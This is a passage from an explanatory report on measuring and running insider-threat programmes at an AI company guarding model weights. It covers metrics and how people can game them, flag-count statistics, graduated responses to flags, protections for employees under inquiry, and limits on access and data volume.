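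**Screening coverage** may fall because new staff are getting access faster than the company can check them. A manager can raise it quickly by removing unchecked people's access or by leaving them off the list of people with access, but only removing their access makes the weights safer. An auditor can detect such omissions by comparing the list with the accounts that can open the weights. The age of the oldest overdue check matters because coverage is the same whether 48 checks are a day late or a year late.

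Coverage of 100 percent, even when reported honestly, is only as good as the checks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the commercial checks that most technology companies use as insufficient against state-backed infiltrators. INSA, a US trade association for intelligence and national security, warns against counting activities that don't help anyone make a decision. Its *Measuring the Effectiveness of Insider Threat Programs* (2022) gives the number of record checks as an example. A company could run 400 checks a month and still miss the people who can copy the weights.

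The flag rate may fall because staff are behaving more cautiously, because someone raised the score cut-off, or because a log stopped recording. Analysts can improve the workload ratio by closing flags unread. If the ratio stays above 1, it is better to narrow the noisiest rule. INSA suggests tracking the number of events per person for each rule to see which thresholds to adjust to avoid false positives.

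**The share of inquiries closed as innocent** should be very high. In the invented company of 4,000, 80 of the 82 flagged people are innocent, so the correct figure is about 98 percent. If leaders set a target of 50 percent, analysts could meet it by recording harmless cases, such as a departing employee's holiday photograph, as "policy violations". The company therefore needs separate categories for careless breaches and for inquiries that nobody could resolve. Results for individual rules are more useful than the total. If a rule has led to 200 inquiries and none found wrongdoing, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.5 percent for its precision.

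**Leaver reviews** have the best support, although CERT's cases show that many thieves steal around the time they leave, not that reviews stop them. Gardner and colleagues recommend reviewing at least 30 days of activity before and after someone leaves, and 90 days if the logs exist. The days afterwards matter because employers often forget to close accounts. The definition includes a delay because nobody can finish a review until a month after the person has left. A fall in completed reviews often means that human resources didn't tell IT about a departure in time. An analyst can game the figure by glancing at a few e-mails and marking the review complete. To test for this, the company could occasionally ask a leaver to send a harmless marked file to a personal account, and see whether the review finds it.

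**The flag-rate ratio** can mislead because the groups may do different work. Suppose the invented company flags 16 of its 400 Chinese staff and 66 of the other 3,600, or 4 percent against 1.8 percent. If both groups had the same risk of a flag, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1 percent of the time. But suppose the software flags 8 percent of people who move large files and 1.3 percent of everyone else. If 40 percent of the Chinese staff and 7.5 percent of the others move large files, the difference in their work explains the whole gap.

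If the gap remains among people in the same jobs, the legal team should look for the rule that causes it. A company can hide the problem by adjusting for too much. For example, if a rule about logins from China causes the gap, comparing only people who travel to China will make the gap disappear.

Leaders need the counts behind the percentage of **successful appeals** because the numbers are small. With four appeals a year, one success moves the percentage from 0 to 25. If nobody appeals, the company may have made no mistakes, or staff may be afraid to appeal or not know that they can. A company can also keep the percentage low by settling strong appeals early, so settlements should count as successes.

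### What CERT advises programmes to measure

*Measuring the Effectiveness of a Cyber Insider Threat Mitigation Programme* (Trzeciak, 2024) sets out CERT's advice to measure four things: coverage, such as the percentage of systems with monitoring software; latency, the average time between malicious activity and its discovery; compliance with required controls; and impact, such as the number of incidents prevented. It suggests giving the head of the organisation quantitative figures for the whole enterprise, and giving human resources and legal staff more qualitative information.

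Coverage of systems has the same weakness as coverage of people. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that a company can protect its public product well while leaving its weight storage or research code exposed. A high company-wide percentage is therefore not reassuring if the uncovered systems hold the weights.

Trzeciak also explains why incident counts are hard to interpret. A new programme may find many incidents because nobody was looking before, while a mature one may find fewer because prevention is working. The explanation is plausible, but a programme manager could use it to present either a rise or a fall as success. Before each quarter, the manager should write down which results would count as failure.

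Some of the suggested measures of success reward finding fault. Trzeciak's examples include warning letters for policy violations and referrals to law enforcement. A team that has to justify its budget with these has a reason to send more letters and make more referrals.

The Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threat Metrics and Measures of Effectiveness* (2019) lists seven possible harms from false positives: they can waste analysts' time, alienate employees, make threats worse, reduce morale, drive away good employees, increase privacy claims and lawsuits, and erode support for the programme. But neither these slides nor Trzeciak's propose counting the innocent people whom a programme flags. A company that followed both could double its false accusations without its figures showing a problem. The number of cases opened would rise, and the 2019 slides include that number among seven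 metrics that "prove the value" of a programme.

Most organisations may not know whether their insider-risk programmes work. In an informal INSA survey, only 32 percent of respondents said they could determine their programme's effectiveness.

Regulators may want some of these figures too. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for reports under California, New York and EU rules. On insider threats, it proposes that developers report their vetping processes, records of security violations, insider-risk statistics and the number of people with each level of access. The paper acknowledges that this goes beyond current practice and suggests putting it in a confidential annex, because the details could help a thief. It makes sense to keep score cut-offs secret, but companies could publish the share of inquiries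 that find no wrongdoing, which would be of little use to a thief.

### Why a rise in flags is weak evidence

Suppose the invented company averages 12 flags a month, all of them false alarms that arise independently of one another. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of this kind, gives the chance of exactly k flags in a month:

chance of k flags = 12^k × e^(−12) ÷ k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. The chances of 20 or more flags add up to 2.1 percent, so leaders who treat 20 flags as a warning will get a false warning in about 2 percent of months. The chance of a full year without one is 0.979¹², or about 77 percent, so about 23 percent of years will have at least one false warning.

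Other changes affect the count far more than theft does:

| What changes | Average flags a month | Months with 20 or more | Years with at least one such month |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 12 | 2.1% | 23% |
| **Two more thieves a year, with one flag each** | 12.2 | 2.4% | 25% |
| **Staff grow from 4,000 to 5,000** | 15 | 12.5% | 80% |
| **A new rule adds six flags a month** | 18 | 35% | 99% |
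| **Flags come in clusters** | 12 | 7.5% | 61% |

The last row assumes that the variance of the monthly count is twice the Poisson value, which could easily happen if one project causes several people to be flagged at once.

Dividing by headcount removes the effect of growth but not of new rules or better logging. To remove those effects too, analysts can run last year's rules on this month's logs, leaving out any log sources added since then. If the old rules also produce an unusual number of flags, people's behavior has probably changed. INSA cautions that counts mean little until a company has fully installed its detection tools.

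Even a real change in behaviour may have nothing to do with theft. In a hypothetical example from INSA, a company notices more attempts to connect removable drives. It finds that its policy is unclear, and after it rewrites the policy and explains it to staff, attempts fall by 25 percent.

A month with 20 flags should therefore prompt a review of the rules, the logs and recent projects, but it does not justify treating the 20 people more harshly than if there had been 12 flags. Leaders who watch several indicators will also see more false warnings. With six independent indicators, each with a 2.1 percent chance of a false warning in any month, at least one would cross its threshold in 79 percent of years.

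### Stronger evidence for stronger action

The response to a flag should depend on the evidence about the person flagged. The steps below apply the earlier cost thresholds, and their time limits are untested suggestions.

| Step | When to take it | Who decides | Time limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Automated check** | After every flag | Software looks up work tickets, the destination and what teammates did | Minutes | Calculation |
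| **Private question** | The check finds no explanation | An analyst | Two working days | One hospital trial |
| **Discreet inquiry** | The answer conflicts with the logs, or an independent fact points to theft | Head of the insider-risk team, with a lawyer | 30 days | Judgement |
| **Access restriction** | There is specific evidence of theft, and the person could still cause a serious loss | An executive outside security | Seven days, unless renewed with written reasons | Judgement |
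| **Dismissal or referral** | Evidence that innocent people almost never produce, after the employee has had a chance to answer | A panel that includes someone new to the case | A date set in advance | Calculation and judgement |

The private question can be a short message asking the engineer what last night's 300-gigabyte copy was for. If asking harms an innocent person five times as much as silently checking the logs, then under the earlier formula with a moderate benefit, asking is justified when the chance of guilt is at least 0.5 percent. A flag with a precision of 2.2 percent is well above that threshold.

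A hospital trial suggests that a mild message can change behaviour. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports on 444 employees of a large medical centre who had opened patients' records without permission. The centre e-mailed 219 of them on the same night to point out the breach, and did not e-mail the other 225. Only 2 percent of those who got the e-mail did it again during the seven-month trial, compared with 40 percent of the rest.

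That is a very large difference, but the trial included only confirmed breaches, so it can't show how innocent people react to such a message. Nearly all the repeat breaches involved the same patient as before, which looks more like curiosity about someone the employee knew than theft for profit. One of the researchers also works for Protenus, a company that sells monitoring software to hospitals. For an AI company, the result supports sending a polite message to people who are careless or nosy, but it is much weaker evidence that a message would deter someone who plans to sell weights.

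Questioning an engineer may also warn a real thief. The company should therefore keep its logs where the engineer can't alter them and check the engineer's answer against them, which Google failed to do with Linwei Ding. If an engineer is sending model weights to an unknown server, the system can pause the transfer until a colleague confirms it. A pause would only delay an innocent engineer, whereas locking their account could stop all their work and alert their team.

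An access restriction should cover only what the evidence concerns. An engineer under investigation for copying model weights can lose permission to make bulk copies and still read code, attend meetings and get paid. The restriction should also end automatically unless someone renews it, because if the case is never resolved, the restriction can become a punishment that nobody decided on.

### Protecting the person under inquiry

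Gardner and colleagues warn that an allegation "can never be fully retracted", because the people who heard it will remember it even after investigators clear the person. They recommend that other departments supply information but only a small core team receive and analyse it. When the team needs one accountant's login times, it should request the records of the whole accounting department and another team, so that the request doesn't reveal a name. This protects the accountant but somewhat reduces everyone else's privacy, so the team should delete the other records unread.

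The company should also log every time someone opens an inquiry file. Gardner and colleagues point out that people can use an insider-risk programme to accuse a colleague falsely or to hide thefts by the programme's own staff. A reviewer from outside the security team, with the authority to close a case, would make both harder. The reviewer should see the facts before the software's score and look for an innocent explanation. Gardner and colleagues likewise think that investigators who look for evidence against their suspicions will be fairer to people the software has wrongly flagged.

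Before dismissing an employee, the company should give them the specific allegation and the main evidence in writing, with trade secrets removed where necessary. The employee also needs a way to get e-mails, tickets and logs that might support their account. Where the law gives staff no right to correct their data, a company could still let them add a correction to their file, even one it disputes.

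When the company deletes the file of an inquiry that cleared someone, it can keep an unnamed record of the outcome, the rule that raised the flag and how long the inquiry took. That is enough to calculate most of the indicators above.

These safeguards are based mostly on judgement. The CERT National Insider Threat Center offered its own advice on the unintended harms of insider-threat programmes "until empirical evidence is available". A company could gather some evidence by having two reviewers judge the same closed cases, one with the software's score and one without, and counting how often they disagree.

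### Limiting what one person can take

All of these steps begin with a suspicion about someone. A company can also limit how much anyone can take, which works even if the thief is never identified. According to *AI Security Priorities*, RAND considers it a priority to cut the number of people with access to sensitive systems.

Suppose 200 people can copy the weights and thieves are as common among them as in the whole company, so the expected number of thieves in this group is 0.1 in a given year. The company's current software catches 25 percent of thieves in time, roughly the same as in Google's test with volunteers, and flags 2 percent of innocent people each year. The company can either buy software that catches 50 percent of thieves in time or restrict access to 30 people.

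| Choice | Thieves with access each year | Thefts missed each year | Innocent people with access flagged each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No change** | 0.1 | 0.075 | 4 |
| **Better software** | 0.1 | 0.05 | 4 |
| **Access for 30 people** | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.6 |

Doubling the software's sensitivity prevents a third of the missed thefts, while restricting access prevents 85 percent. The 85 percent figure is probably too high, because a determined thief would try to become one of the 30. Even if restricting access worked only half as well, it would prevent about 43 percent, still somewhat more than the better software.

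A limit on volume can help even against someone who needs access. In one of CERT's cases, a research chemist opened more than 15,000 documents and 20,000 abstracts in the four months before leaving for a competitor. The employer noticed only after the chemist had resigned, and then found that the chemist had downloaded 15 times as much as the next heaviest user. Capping everyone at twice that user's total would have limited the chemist to about 13 percent of what was taken, without stopping anyone else. However, the employer would have had to choose the cap in advance, without knowing how much a thief would want.

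*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) assumes that a typical frontier AI company already limits outgoing data and requires several people to approve access to its most sensitive assets. Approval helps only if the approvers read the request. A company can check this by occasionally sending requests with no valid reason and counting how many approvers refuse.

Limits can slow down work. If 200 researchers each lose an hour a week waiting for approvals, the company loses about 10,000 hours a year, or five full-time jobs. The delays may also lead people to make unofficial copies, which would be worse for security. Limits should be well above what ordinary work requires, with a quick way to get an exception. They also do little to protect an idea that an engineer can remember or a conversation that someone can record, so a company still needs logs and inquiries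 for those.

No published trial compares theft at companies with and without such limits, so the case for them rests on calculation and expert judgement. Theis warns that adding controls doesn't necessarily make an insider incident less likely, and wants organisations to state in numbers how much risk they will accept. Leaders could require, for example, that nobody acting alone can remove more than 1 percent of a model's weights in a month. The company can test this by asking trusted engineers to remove as much as they can and reporting the largest amount that gets out.
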